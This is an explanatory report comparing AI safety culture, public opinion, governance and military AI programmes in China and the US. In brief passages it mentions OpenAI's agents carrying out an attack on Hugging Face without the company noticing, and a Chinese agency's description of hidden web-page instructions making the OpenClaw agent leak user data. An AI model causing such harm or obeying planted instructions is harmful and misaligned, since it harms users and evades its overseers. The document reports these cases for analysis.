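An internal ByteDance email in October 2026 gave a rare view inside a Chinese developer. It announced a new department for safety and alignment in Seed, the company's AI research unit. According to *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*, in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, Yan Lin will run the department and report directly to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui. The department absorbs the existing Responsible AI team and some of the staff who worked on chat models. Its work includes making agents safer and preventing AI from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

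Chinese media called Seed the country's first frontier laboratory with a separate department of this kind, since most Chinese developers had left such work to company-wide compliance teams. However, Alibaba divides the work between its model team and its security team, and two people familiar with Chinese laboratories told Reuters that Alibaba, Z.ai and Xiaomi had been building teams to evaluate safety. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, an American company.

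The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports that the department is recruiting 10 researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. Seed has promised the department computing power comparable to that of the teams building frontier models.

That promise does not deserve much credit yet, given American experience. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, around the time Leike left, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share.

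The nuclear experts suggested in 1991 that a direct line to senior management is one of the tangible signs of safety culture. ByteDance's department has one, but the manager it reports to is also responsible for building models, so the line's value depends largely on what happens when Yan wants to delay a release and another team doesn't. ByteDance could make its commitment easier to judge by publishing how much computing power the department used in its first year and whether the department had ever delayed a launch.

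### How air traffic control measures safety culture

Staff surveys are another way to study an organisation's habits. *Safety sans frontières* (Reader, Noort and colleagues, 2015) analysed questionnaires from 5,176 operational staff and 1,230 managers in European air traffic control, across 17 countries. The work was done carefully enough to make the answers comparable between countries. The questions covered topics such as whether managers support safety and whether people feel able to report incidents.

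Before comparing countries, the researchers tested whether the questions meant the same thing in each. If several questions all measure trust in the reporting system, people who answer one favourably should tend to answer the others favourably, and this pattern should be similar in Sweden and Spain. If one question follows the pattern in Sweden but not in Spain, Spanish staff are probably reading it differently. For average scores to be comparable, two people with the same degree of trust should also give about the same answers, whichever country they live in.

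Using multigroup confirmatory factor analysis, Reader and colleagues found that their questionnaire worked consistently across countries and between managers and operational staff. Scores were highest in northern Europe, lower in the west and east, and lowest in the south.

*The relationship between national culture and safety culture* (Noort, Reader and colleagues, 2016) analysed answers from 13,616 employees in 21 countries. Safety culture scores were lower in countries with high "uncertainty avoidance", a measure of how uncomfortable people tend to be with ambiguity and how much they rely on rules to reduce it. People in such countries may, for example, be more anxious about reporting an incident or less open to unfamiliar views.

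Noort and colleagues proposed adjusting for this by comparing each organisation with what its national norms would predict. For example, if the predicted score is 3.2 out of 5 in one country and 3.8 in another, an organisation that scores 3.4 in the first does better than expected, while one that scores 3.6 in the second does worse, although its raw score is higher.

The adjusted score is useful for finding managers who do well in difficult circumstances, but less useful to a passenger. If people in some country really are more afraid to report mistakes, the lower raw score reflects a danger that adjusting for national norms would hide. The questionnaires also measure staff perceptions, which may differ from how often things go wrong.

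### Why there is no equivalent for AI developers

Nobody appears to have published a survey of staff at AI developers that allows comparison between countries. The closest is the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, which has 16 questions about whistleblowing policies, but each company gives a single official answer to it instead of individual staff responding. Large surveys of AI researchers have covered what they expect from the technology, but this doesn't show what they think of their employers, since a researcher can be very worried about AI and still think highly of their own employer, or the reverse.

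A survey of AI companies would need to test whether respondents understand its terms the same way, especially *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security". If engineers in Beijing read *anquan* and thought of banned political content, while engineers in California read "safety" and thought of escaping agents, their average answers would not be comparable. Concrete questions would help, such as "In the past year, did your team delay a release because of a test result?" or "Could you report a dangerous flaw without harming your career?"

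Getting honest answers would be harder. Staff would need to trust that their employer couldn't identify them, which is difficult in a safety team of ten people. In China, a foreign organisation would also have to work through a licensed survey agency, and respondents might worry about the government as well as their managers. Institutions from several countries could share a questionnaire, with a local partner collecting the answers in each country.

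Even if a survey of American and Chinese developers succeeded, any difference between the two countries would be hard to explain. It could come from national norms, regulation, how capable the companies' models are, or which companies agreed to take part. The European researchers had 21 countries to compare, so they could look for a relationship between national norms and safety scores.

Companies with staff in both countries could help separate these causes. If ByteDance's new department grows well beyond its first 10 recruits, researchers could ask the same questions in Beijing and San Jose, where staff would share an employer and internal rules. A large difference between the two offices would suggest that the country where people work affects how they answer. If the two offices gave similar answers that differed from those at OpenAI, that would suggest the company matters more than the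 country.

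## Public debate about AI risk in different countries

Pollsters have asked the public about AI in dozens of countries, though surveys of AI developers' staff may be lacking. Chinese respondents are usually among the most optimistic and Americans among the least. Many optimists also worry about the risks, and people in China have less freedom to voice their worries or organise around them, so this optimism doesn't show that Chinese people are unconcerned. Leaders' statements can also differ from public opinion. Xi Jinping has spoken more directly than America's leaders about losing control of AI, although the American public seems more worried.

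### What opinion surveys found

The polling company Ipsos surveys adults online in about 30 countries each year, and its 2025 round had 23,216 respondents. Stanford HAI reports only modest shifts in opinion over the years. The set of countries changes between rounds, so the world average can change even if opinion within each country stays the same.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, also online, with funding from the consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne. They had the questions translated into local languages and back again to check that the meaning hadn't changed. For questions about attitudes, they randomly assigned each respondent to consider generative AI tools, AI in health care, AI in hiring, or AI in general. The answers therefore combine views on hospital software with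 views on chatbots, and are weak evidence of what people think of the most advanced systems.

In 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed nationally representative samples in 25 countries, including 28,333 adults outside the US. The survey did not include China.

| Survey | Question | China | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2024 | Do AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks? | 83% yes | 39% yes | Indonesia 80%, Canada 40%, Netherlands 36% |
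| Gillespie and colleagues, 2024–25 | Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | 69% yes | 35% yes | – |
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | Are you more concerned than excited about AI? | Not surveyed | 50% yes | Italy 50%, South Korea 16%, median 34% |

The figures of 69% and 35% come from *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026). They are plausible, since KPMG (2025) reports in its summary of the Chinese results that only 10% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. But KPMG also gives 69% as the share who consider current safeguards sufficient, so Wang may have confused the two questions.

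In June 2026, the Pew Research Center found that 52% of 3,488 American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned.

Very few South Koreans are mainly concerned about AI, even though they have a free press and competitive elections, so China's optimism is not necessarily a result of censorship. Indonesians are about as positive as the Chinese in the Ipsos survey. Fast economic growth within living memory may explain some of this optimism, because people whose lives improved along with technology have reason to expect further improvement.

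Pew also asked people whom they trusted to regulate AI. Stanford HAI reports that across the 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the US and 27% China. Few respondents are likely to have read any of the rules, so the answers are better evidence of each government's reputation than of how well it regulates.

### Sampling, wording and caution

Ipsos warns that its samples in China and several other countries are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Gillespie and colleagues aimed for representative samples, but people who never go online couldn't take part. Respondents in three countries were also more urban than the population.

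This bias is probably too small to explain the gap between China and the US. If the Ipsos survey missed the least connected 30% of Chinese adults, and only half of them would have agreed that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, the national figure would fall from 83% to 73%. Even if none of them agreed, it would be 58%, still well above the American 39%.

Respondents' caution about answering politically sensitive questions is harder to correct for. In a 2024 article in The China Quarterly, the political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick compared two ways of asking Chinese citizens whether they supported the Communist Party. When asked directly, more than 90% said they did. In a list experiment, where respondents report only how many statements on a list they agree with so that nobody can tell which ones, support was between 50% and 70%.

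Questions about AI are usually less sensitive than questions about the Party, but some concern the government's performance. A respondent who calls current safeguards insufficient is criticising the state, whereas one who reports wrong answers from a chatbot (62% of KPMG's Chinese respondents had experienced inaccurate results) is only complaining about a product. A list experiment on whether safeguards are sufficient would show how much caution affects the answers.

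A survey of students at elite Chinese universities, published by the Jamestown Foundation in 2024, had a similar problem. *Survey*, a discussion of the poll on the forum LessWrong, points out that respondents gave their WeChat IDs to receive a small payment. One of the researchers thought the students seemed entirely relaxed about taking part, but said this was only an impression. In the poll, 85.3% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI.

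The Jamestown article compares this with two American polls conducted two months apart. One estimated that 82% of adults would support regulation, and the other estimated 55%. Since polls within one country can differ this much, a ten-point gap between two countries where respondents were asked different questions is very weak evidence that opinion differs.

People can be optimistic about AI and still worry about it. In KPMG's Chinese results, 67% were concerned about negative outcomes, 51% had experienced or observed one, 63% thought AI regulation was necessary, and 86% wanted laws and action against AI-generated misinformation. Because 92% accepted or approved of AI, most people in each of these groups must have done so too. They may see AI as both useful and in need of rules.

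The Chinese evidence conflicts most on jobs. In a University College London survey reported by the South China Morning Post in May 2026, fewer than 10% of Chinese respondents worried that AI would make it harder to find work. But Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes fears of displacement that have risen sharply over two years among ordinary people, policy experts and, as far as outsiders can tell, senior officials. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* suggests how both could be true. It argues that repeated upheavals, including one three decades ago, taught Chinese people to treat disruption as inevitable and keep up with it, and that foreigners mistake this for enthusiasm. If so, polls could count people as enthusiasts when they are rushing to learn AI tools because they fear losing their jobs.

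### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers rarely report results by region. The best-known exception is a 2016 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of those contacted, 352 (21%) responded. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a median forecast of 30 years until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America.

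The large difference between the two groups' forecasts concerns when the technology will arrive, not how dangerous it will be. Someone who expects it soon could be either more worried or more enthusiastic about it. Grouping people by where they first studied also places a Tsinghua graduate who works at Google in the Asian group. Both groups have surely changed their forecasts since 2016.

A larger survey from the same project in 2023 had 2,778 respondents and a response rate of about 15%. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Nobody knows whether the 85% who didn't respond would have given similar answers. Response rates may also differ between countries, which complicates national comparisons. If worried researchers are more likely to respond in the United States than in China, the results could show a difference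 in concern that doesn't exist.

### Xi's speech and the meaning of control

In July 2026 Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the first time he had given its keynote. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him as saying that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" as AI advances. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. (MIRI is an American non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, so it has an interest in showing that China would cooperate.)

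People who follow Chinese policy disagree about what Xi meant in his remarks on AI safety. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for both readings. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators described the working definition of safety as security and control of information. He found that Chinese laboratories treat safety mainly as compliance and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. But Triolo heard a leading AI safety researcher joke that Xi's remarks "could have been written by me."

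Cognitive Revolution's host thinks the cynical reading of Xi's speech, in which "control" just means social control, is incomplete rather than wrong. The wording supports him, because Xi linked the need for safeguards to how fast AI is advancing and wanted AI to stay under human control. A leader concerned only with banned opinions would have little reason to say this. However, an earlier Politburo meeting fits both readings. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that the February 2025 session placed AI risks under "public security", next to disaster prevention and food safety, in a wider national security plan.

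What regulators do can also differ from what Xi says without either being insincere. Officials already have tests for political content but are only starting to develop tests for loss of control, so they will keep enforcing the rules on political content for a while. China is drafting a mandatory standard for agents, which should show its priorities better than another speech would.

American leaders have said much less about these dangers. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", and Trump has mostly talked about winning. Cognitive Revolution's host thinks Xi looks hawkish on safety by comparison. But the two speeches were 17 months apart, and AI systems became much more capable in between. Wang notes that Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced an agreement to cooperate on AI guardrails.

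The speeches also had different purposes. Xi was promoting a new intergovernmental organisation with 29 founding members, most of them developing countries, and a promise of safe AI helps to attract more members. The US government opposes that kind of arrangement. When the United Nations appointed a scientific panel on AI, the US objected that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate", according to Concordia AI. A country that rejects UN oversight can still have AI regulation at home, as the US does in California. An American vice-president's speech is therefore a weaker guide to what American developers must do than Xi's speech is to the direction of Chinese policy.

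### Joint statements and open letters

Scientists from the two countries have agreed on more than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023, have produced several joint statements. Signatories include Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian; Stuart Russell, who was born in Britain and teaches in California; and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Their Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

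The Chinese signatories are well connected. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how the China AI Safety and Development Association raised the standing of Yao, of former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and of Xue Lan, an important adviser to the State Council. Their position gives them a chance to influence policy, but also a reason to avoid embarrassing the government. Their warnings are therefore good evidence that officials tolerate talk of extreme risks, but weaker evidence of what a less well-connected critic could say.

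In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did Yao and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Zhang may not think the matter is urgent, since he predicted in a lecture that Concordia AI summarises that fully autonomous, adaptive general AI would take 15 to 20 years to build. But he also said the threat of misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had already risen from low to medium.

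The number of signatures from each country would be a poor measure of national concern, because an American organisation ran the campaign, anyone who heard about it could sign online, and more people heard about it in countries where the press covered it.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 is even less suitable for such a count. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed it after the attack on Hugging Face. They asked the US government to help pace the industry. An engineer at Alibaba had little reason to sign a petition to Washington, and might have got into trouble for it. The signatories' employers are also a poor guide to their nationality. The think tank MacroPolo found that, in 2022, about as many top AI researchers at American institutions had first degrees from China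 as from the US.

OpenAI supported the letter as a company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi, reprints the company's statement that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future", which commits OpenAI to very little now. Staff also take less risk by signing a letter their employer endorses than by contradicting their employer, so the number of signatures may exaggerate how freely people at these companies speak.

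There is little evidence so far of how Chinese commentators received the letter. Concordia AI covered it in a September newsletter that also covered TC260's new framework. Euronews judged in July that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down. The Global Times was hostile to Amodei's related proposal in September, but it is a state newspaper responding to an American executive who wants democracies to stay ahead, so its reaction isn't a good guide to what Chinese researchers think of a letter from American staff.

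### Who can organise

In the US, a parent who believes a chatbot contributed to a child's suicide can sue the company, give interviews and join a campaign group. Wang describes many kinds of organised critics, including digital rights groups, trade unions and environmental activists who oppose data centres. Some opponents have turned violent, and police have warned of "anti-tech extremism".

China has few independent organisations of this kind, because the government has spent years suppressing non-governmental groups, labour activists and human rights lawyers. Wang argues that this control, rather than public consent, explains why the Chinese debate is quiet. The clearest example is the treatment of Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua who criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019. When she later warned that a national digital identity scheme would extend state control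 over people's lives, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account.

Censors have also removed some milder articles about AI. Wang mentions one that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools and another that warned of falling quality in creative work. But people can complain about scams and job losses, especially if they present these as problems for a responsible government to solve. People widely discussed a court's ruling that a company couldn't fire an employee on the grounds that AI had taken over the job.

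Catastrophic risk seems to be a permitted subject of public debate in China. According to Concordia AI, two groups of Chinese legal scholars highlighted extreme risks in early 2026 in their work on a possible AI law, and state media widely shared one of their articles. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* finds that academics, engineers and media commentators increasingly question the optimism of official advisers. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* reports that Western essays on advanced AI remain freely available in China, that large technology and finance outlets cover them, and that officials haven't systematically politicised them.

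This suggests that censorship doesn't fully explain why the public is so quiet. If people can read and write about AI escaping human control but few campaign about it, some may find the idea remote. The restrictions probably matter more when the state itself is the source of the danger, as with surveillance, and when people try to turn an opinion into organised pressure.

The split between Western non-profits, such as Apollo Research in London, and Chinese universities also affects which ideas people can pursue. According to the host of Cognitive Revolution, a few unusual people in the West could persuade one wealthy patron to fund them and spend a decade on an unpopular idea without a university's approval, as long as they kept the patron happy. Chinese safety researchers mostly have conventional academic careers, though Concordia AI works outside the universities. The host asked one professor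 who had published a lot on AI safety whether colleagues exchanged estimates of the probability of catastrophe over lunch. The professor said no, and asked whether Americans really did that. He also considered *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario of AI takeover, "too political".

### The Tsinghua safety hub

Parts of the Chinese debate are public but easy for foreigners to miss. In July 2026 Tsinghua University's College of AI launched an AI safety hub in Beijing, whose founding board includes a European professor who is moving there. At the launch, which the host of the Cognitive Revolution podcast attended, speakers said they wanted to match Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, two centres where safety researchers share offices. They counted about 16 such hubs worldwide, and planned to send students abroad and bring in residents from other countries. In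 their slides, they credited earlier work by METR, Apollo, Redwood and Britain's AI Security Institute.

The podcast's team searched in English and Chinese for coverage of the organisation and found only Tsinghua's own announcement, in Chinese. The team may have missed other journalists' coverage. But an analyst who lists national safety organisations from English sources could easily leave this one out, much as databases restricted to English miss Chinese papers.

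People in China pay much more attention to the American debate than Americans pay to the Chinese one. The host learned of a large Chinese technology company that uses an AI agent to read American discussions of AI safety and write a daily report on them. Chinese experts may therefore know more about the American debate than American experts know about theirs, so an American's impression that "nobody in China talks about this" is very weak evidence.

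### The OpenClaw warnings

People in China widely discussed the dangers of AI agents in early 2026, when OpenClaw became a craze. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can install and connect to their own files and accounts. Chinese users jokingly called running it "raising lobsters", after its lobster symbol.

Concordia AI describes how officials responded to the agent. On 5 February, a vulnerability database under the industry ministry carried a warning of relatively high security risks in some versions. In mid-March, the national cybersecurity emergency team described how hidden instructions in a web page could make the agent leak a user's data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", in which it also warned that the agent could help spread misinformation.

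The phrase "safe lobster farming manual" passed a million views on RedNote, a social network, and people forwarded a People's Daily report on the March warning more than 100,000 times on WeChat. A million views is modest for a platform with hundreds of millions of users, and some viewers probably just found the phrase funny. The forwards are better evidence of concern, since people usually forward a security warning because they think a friend needs it.

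Officials and researchers then followed the warnings with practical measures. TC260 drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the agent safely, an industry alliance tested the cloud platforms that host it, and university teams published security tools and a patch. Concordia AI expects the episode to speed up Chinese standards for agents. However, thirteen Chinese companies had signed commitments on agent safety in early February, and standards bodies were already drafting rules, so the public discussion did not prompt all of this work.

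Most of the debate started with government warnings and concerned how to use OpenClaw safely. Nobody seems to have organised a campaign to hold its promoters responsible or to question whether the state should encourage agents at all. An American craze on this scale would probably also have produced lawsuits and hearings.

### Does open argument make developers safer?

There are good reasons to expect public debate to improve safety at AI companies. Outsiders notice faults that a company has missed or would rather not disclose. Hugging Face reported the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and within about a week of OpenAI's admission, more than 1,100 employees were asking for a slower pace. In 2024, press coverage made OpenAI abandon its non-disparagement agreements within days.

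Independent groups also seem to push safety harder than governments. The UN received more than 1,500 submissions before its first global meeting on AI governance in July 2026. Graylin reports that most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritized building capacity. A country that suppresses independent groups therefore loses some of the people most likely to raise the subject. It also loses protection against the state's mistakes, since Lao's criticism of surveillance can't influence policy if nobody can read it.

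The United States has had the loudest public debate about AI risk, but it also had the most serious known incidents of 2026, and years of debate hadn't made OpenAI monitor its agents the way its own researchers thought it should. Open debate can even make developers less careful by spreading the claim that China will race ahead regardless, which is one of the most effective arguments against American safety rules.

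The Chinese government has also imposed restrictions with little pressure from campaigners. It delayed chatbot launches for about six months in 2023 and banned AI companions for minors in 2026. It pays attention to public opinion but does not let people organise. Sheehan writes that the Communist Party is now worried about public anxiety over jobs, and previews a policy response.

Expert debate may also influence Chinese rules, though observers disagree about how much. AI Frontiers cites Sheehan's research, which suggests that academics, journalists and company researchers absorb ideas from foreign debates and pass them on to regulators. But Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* finds that much of the academic discussion seems to have had limited influence on policy. Both could be right about different periods, since officials probably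 had more use for outside ideas when they were first writing the rules than they do now.

On balance, open debate has been better at exposing dangerous conduct than at preventing it. Exposure is still valuable, because a developer that expects its accidents to become public has a reason to avoid them, and others can learn from those that happen. A government that cares about safety can achieve some of the same results through inspection, but the public then depends on the government to look for the right dangers and act when it finds them.

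Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments broke their promise to publish a safety framework and seem to have faced little criticism at home, while journalists and non-profits checked whether American companies kept theirs. If the Tsinghua hub or another Chinese institution published a list of companies that had kept their promises, and the missing frameworks then appeared, that would be good evidence that public criticism changes what Chinese developers do.

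## Military and secret programmes

Public criticism has little effect on work that the public doesn't know about. Every country with a strong military keeps some of its AI development secret, so outsiders have to infer what is being developed from purchases, budgets, patents and occasional leaks. These sources give outsiders a fair idea of what armed forces want from AI, but a much poorer idea of how large the secret programmes are and almost no idea of how carefully anyone tests the resulting systems.

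A fair comparison between countries matches companies with companies and secret programmes with secret programmes. People often compare one country's companies with another country's army instead. OpenAI publishes system cards and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, does not, but the Pentagon doesn't publish them for its classified systems either. Comparing DeepSeek's downloadable models with the classified annex to the Pentagon's AI strategy would just as easily make China look like the open country.

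### Procurement notices

The PLA publishes many of its requests for bids because it wants offers from companies outside the traditional arms industry. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which also runs ETO, has studied these notices in detail. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* covers purchases in 2020. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) identifies the winners of AI contracts in 2023 and 2024. *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines requests from the same two years.

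| Study | Period | Documents | Main sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | April–November 2020 | 66,207 procurement records | 343 AI contracts among 18,354 public equipment awards |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2023–2024 | 2,857 AI award notices | 338 organisations with at least two contracts, out of 1,560 winners |
| Probasco and colleagues | 2023–2024 | More than 9,000 AI requests | Requests on command, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting |

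One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and others were for tools to make deepfakes. Many requests gave suppliers only three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out prototypes.

The main error is to assume that the PLA has a capability because it requested it. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems, and they can't tell whether the PLA adopted anything that came out of the proposals. They also don't cite individual documents, which are sensitive and no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check their interpretation.

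The 2020 records include entries for classified notices, so they give a rough idea of how much is hidden. About a quarter of all notices were confidential or secret, including 52% of statements of what the PLA needed and 13% of contracts awarded by competitive bidding. Public notices are therefore a better guide to what the PLA buys off the shelf than to what it hopes to develop.

Analysts can also count one purchase twice. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe a March 2025 notice for a cyber training range that would use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a wire story about a congressional report, describes a notice dated 10 July that uses the same two phrases. The two notices may be for different stages of one project.

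### Budgets

CSET estimated that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. It found that AI made up 1.9% of public equipment contracts and applied that percentage to an equipment budget of about $86 billion. CSET called the result a minimum because the most expensive projects are probably classified.

However, 1.9% is AI's share of the number of contracts, not of their value. The AI contracts with a listed price averaged $240,000. If the average equipment contract was worth twice that, the same method would give about $0.8 billion. The award notices that McFaul and colleagues collected add up to $535.5 million over two years, or roughly $270 million a year. That total leaves out secret contracts, the roughly one-quarter of public contracts that list no price, and some missing notices from early 2023. Even so, estimates can change a lot depending on the method.

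Differing definitions make military AI spending as hard to compare as secrecy does. CSET judged Chinese spending to be roughly equal to the $0.8–1.3 billion that the US military spent on AI in 2020. But over a third of the Chinese AI contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, and the American figure excludes a further $1.7–3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. Including those systems raises the American total to $2.5–4.8 billion, compared with CSET's range of $1.6–2.7 billion for China.

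American budgets are also hard to compare over time. The Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion for AI in its 2025 budget and $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. Most of the difference comes from the new category.

### Patents, job advertisements and doctrine

Patents and papers show what researchers have tried. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI* carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many by people with military links. These documents describe distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In one paper, members of a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise military software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries.

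Such papers may not represent the PLA's best work. GPT-3.5 was already several years old when the paper appeared, and censors are least likely to approve papers on the most sensitive projects. Patent records are also incomplete in the US, where the patent office can order an inventor to keep an application secret. Thousands of these orders are in force.

Job advertisements can reveal an organisation that doesn't officially exist. In 2020 an anonymous group called Intrusion Truth noticed that several little-known technology companies on the Chinese island of Hainan were advertising for hackers in similar words and with overlapping contact details. In 2021 American prosecutors alleged that one of the companies, Hainan Xiandun, was a front for state hackers. Advertisements show whom an employer hoped to hire, but they don't show whether anyone took the job. Several advertisements for one vacancy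 can also make a small team look like a large programme.

Military doctrine describes what commanders intend to do with AI. PLA writers call the goal "intelligentization", in which AI speeds up decisions and guides more precise attacks. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision-support software partly as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. The usual error is to treat one author's view as policy. According to CSET, some PLA officers have serious reservations about lethal autonomous weapons, while laboratories affiliated with the Chinese military work on target recognition and fire control that such weapons could use. Citing only the officers or only the laboratories would make the PLA look cautious or reckless, respectively.

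### Leaks and defectors

Leaks are one of the few sources on how soldiers use AI in practice. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 interviewed six intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said that staff often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli army disputed this account and said that analysts must check each target independently. Budgets and doctrine would not reveal how long staff spend on each target. But the six officers may not be typical, and people who talk to journalists often object to what they saw.

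Reporting bias affects leaks too. In 2018, Google staff exposed the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, and thousands of employees then protested. A list of leaked military projects will over-represent American and Israeli projects relative to Chinese and Russian ones.

Defectors may know a programme from the inside, but they also have reasons to say what their hosts want to hear. An Iraqi engineer whom intelligence agencies called Curveball told German officials that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The US used his story to help justify the 2003 invasion, and he later admitted he had made it up.

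### Russia

Russia would be a useful third case, but CSET's method would find much less there, because since 2017 the government has let the defence ministry keep purchases off the public procurement website. An analyst who used the method might wrongly conclude that Russia buys little military AI.

Drones captured in the war in Ukraine are a different source of evidence. Ukrainian military intelligence takes them apart, and in 2025 it described a Russian model, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself, using a Chinese-made computer with an Nvidia processor. Ukraine has an interest in embarrassing the suppliers, but wreckage is harder to invent than a defector's story. It also shows that a weapon reached the battlefield, which a procurement notice can't. It doesn't show how the Russian army tested the drone or how often the drone chose the wrong target.

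### Safety rules for military AI

The United States has published more rules for military AI than China or Russia. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to undergo realistic testing. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #68* notes that the Pentagon adopted principles in 2020 that emphasised testing, human oversight and the ability to shut systems down.

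In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US defence department (which now calls itself the Department of War), signed an "AI-first" strategy. In the memo, he told staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The Center for AI Safety cites this line as a sign that the Pentagon now puts speed before safety and testing. But the memo doesn't define "alignment", and the line comes from a paragraph about speed and learning, so Hegseth could have meant alignment between offices.

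In clearer passages, Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate where they inhibit rapid experimentation. He wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and he created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Because Directive 3000.09 is a policy, the board could presumably waive parts of it, but it could not waive the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons.

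The memo orders officials to measure how fast they deploy AI, how much staff use it and how it affects missions. It doesn't order them to count errors or accidents. The nuclear experts of 1991 wanted a written policy that put safety above schedules, and Hegseth's policy comes close to doing the reverse. But an order doesn't show what units did, and a careful commander could still test a model thoroughly in 30 days.

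China's official positions sound more cautious but commit the PLA to little. In a 2021 paper for the United Nations, China called for human control over weapons. It has supported a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons since 2018, but defines them so narrowly that few real systems would qualify. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China didn't endorse the military AI guidelines at a summit in Seoul that year, and both China and the US declined to sign the declaration at the next summit, in Spain in February 2026. In 2023 the US voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, China abstained and Russia voted against it.

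These documents are not directly comparable, because Hegseth's memo gives his own officials orders they must follow, while China's papers are written for diplomats. The PLA doesn't seem to have published any equivalent of Directive 3000.09 or Hegseth's memo. It may have internal rules that are stricter than the American ones, or orders to hurry that are just as blunt.

### Military links of commercial developers

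American developers' military links are mostly public. In 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Earlier that year, Google had dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. In Europe, Mistral has an agreement with the French armed forces ministry.

Contracts can put pressure on developers to loosen their own safety rules. Hegseth told officials to add "any lawful use" language to AI contracts and to avoid models whose usage policies restrict lawful military applications. The Center for AI Safety cites a Reuters report that Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon because it resisted the use of its models for autonomous targeting or surveillance.

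Most of the evidence on China comes from the military rather than the AI companies. A Reuters investigation, carried in Taipei Times (2025), found a dozen PLA tenders that year naming DeepSeek and only one naming Alibaba's Qwen. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from around the same time, counts dozens of documents over six months. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond to Reuters. When a White House memo in November 2025 accused Alibaba of helping the PLA, the company flatly denied it. Zhipu (now Z.ai) said the American government had no factual basis for putting it on a trade blacklist in January 2025.

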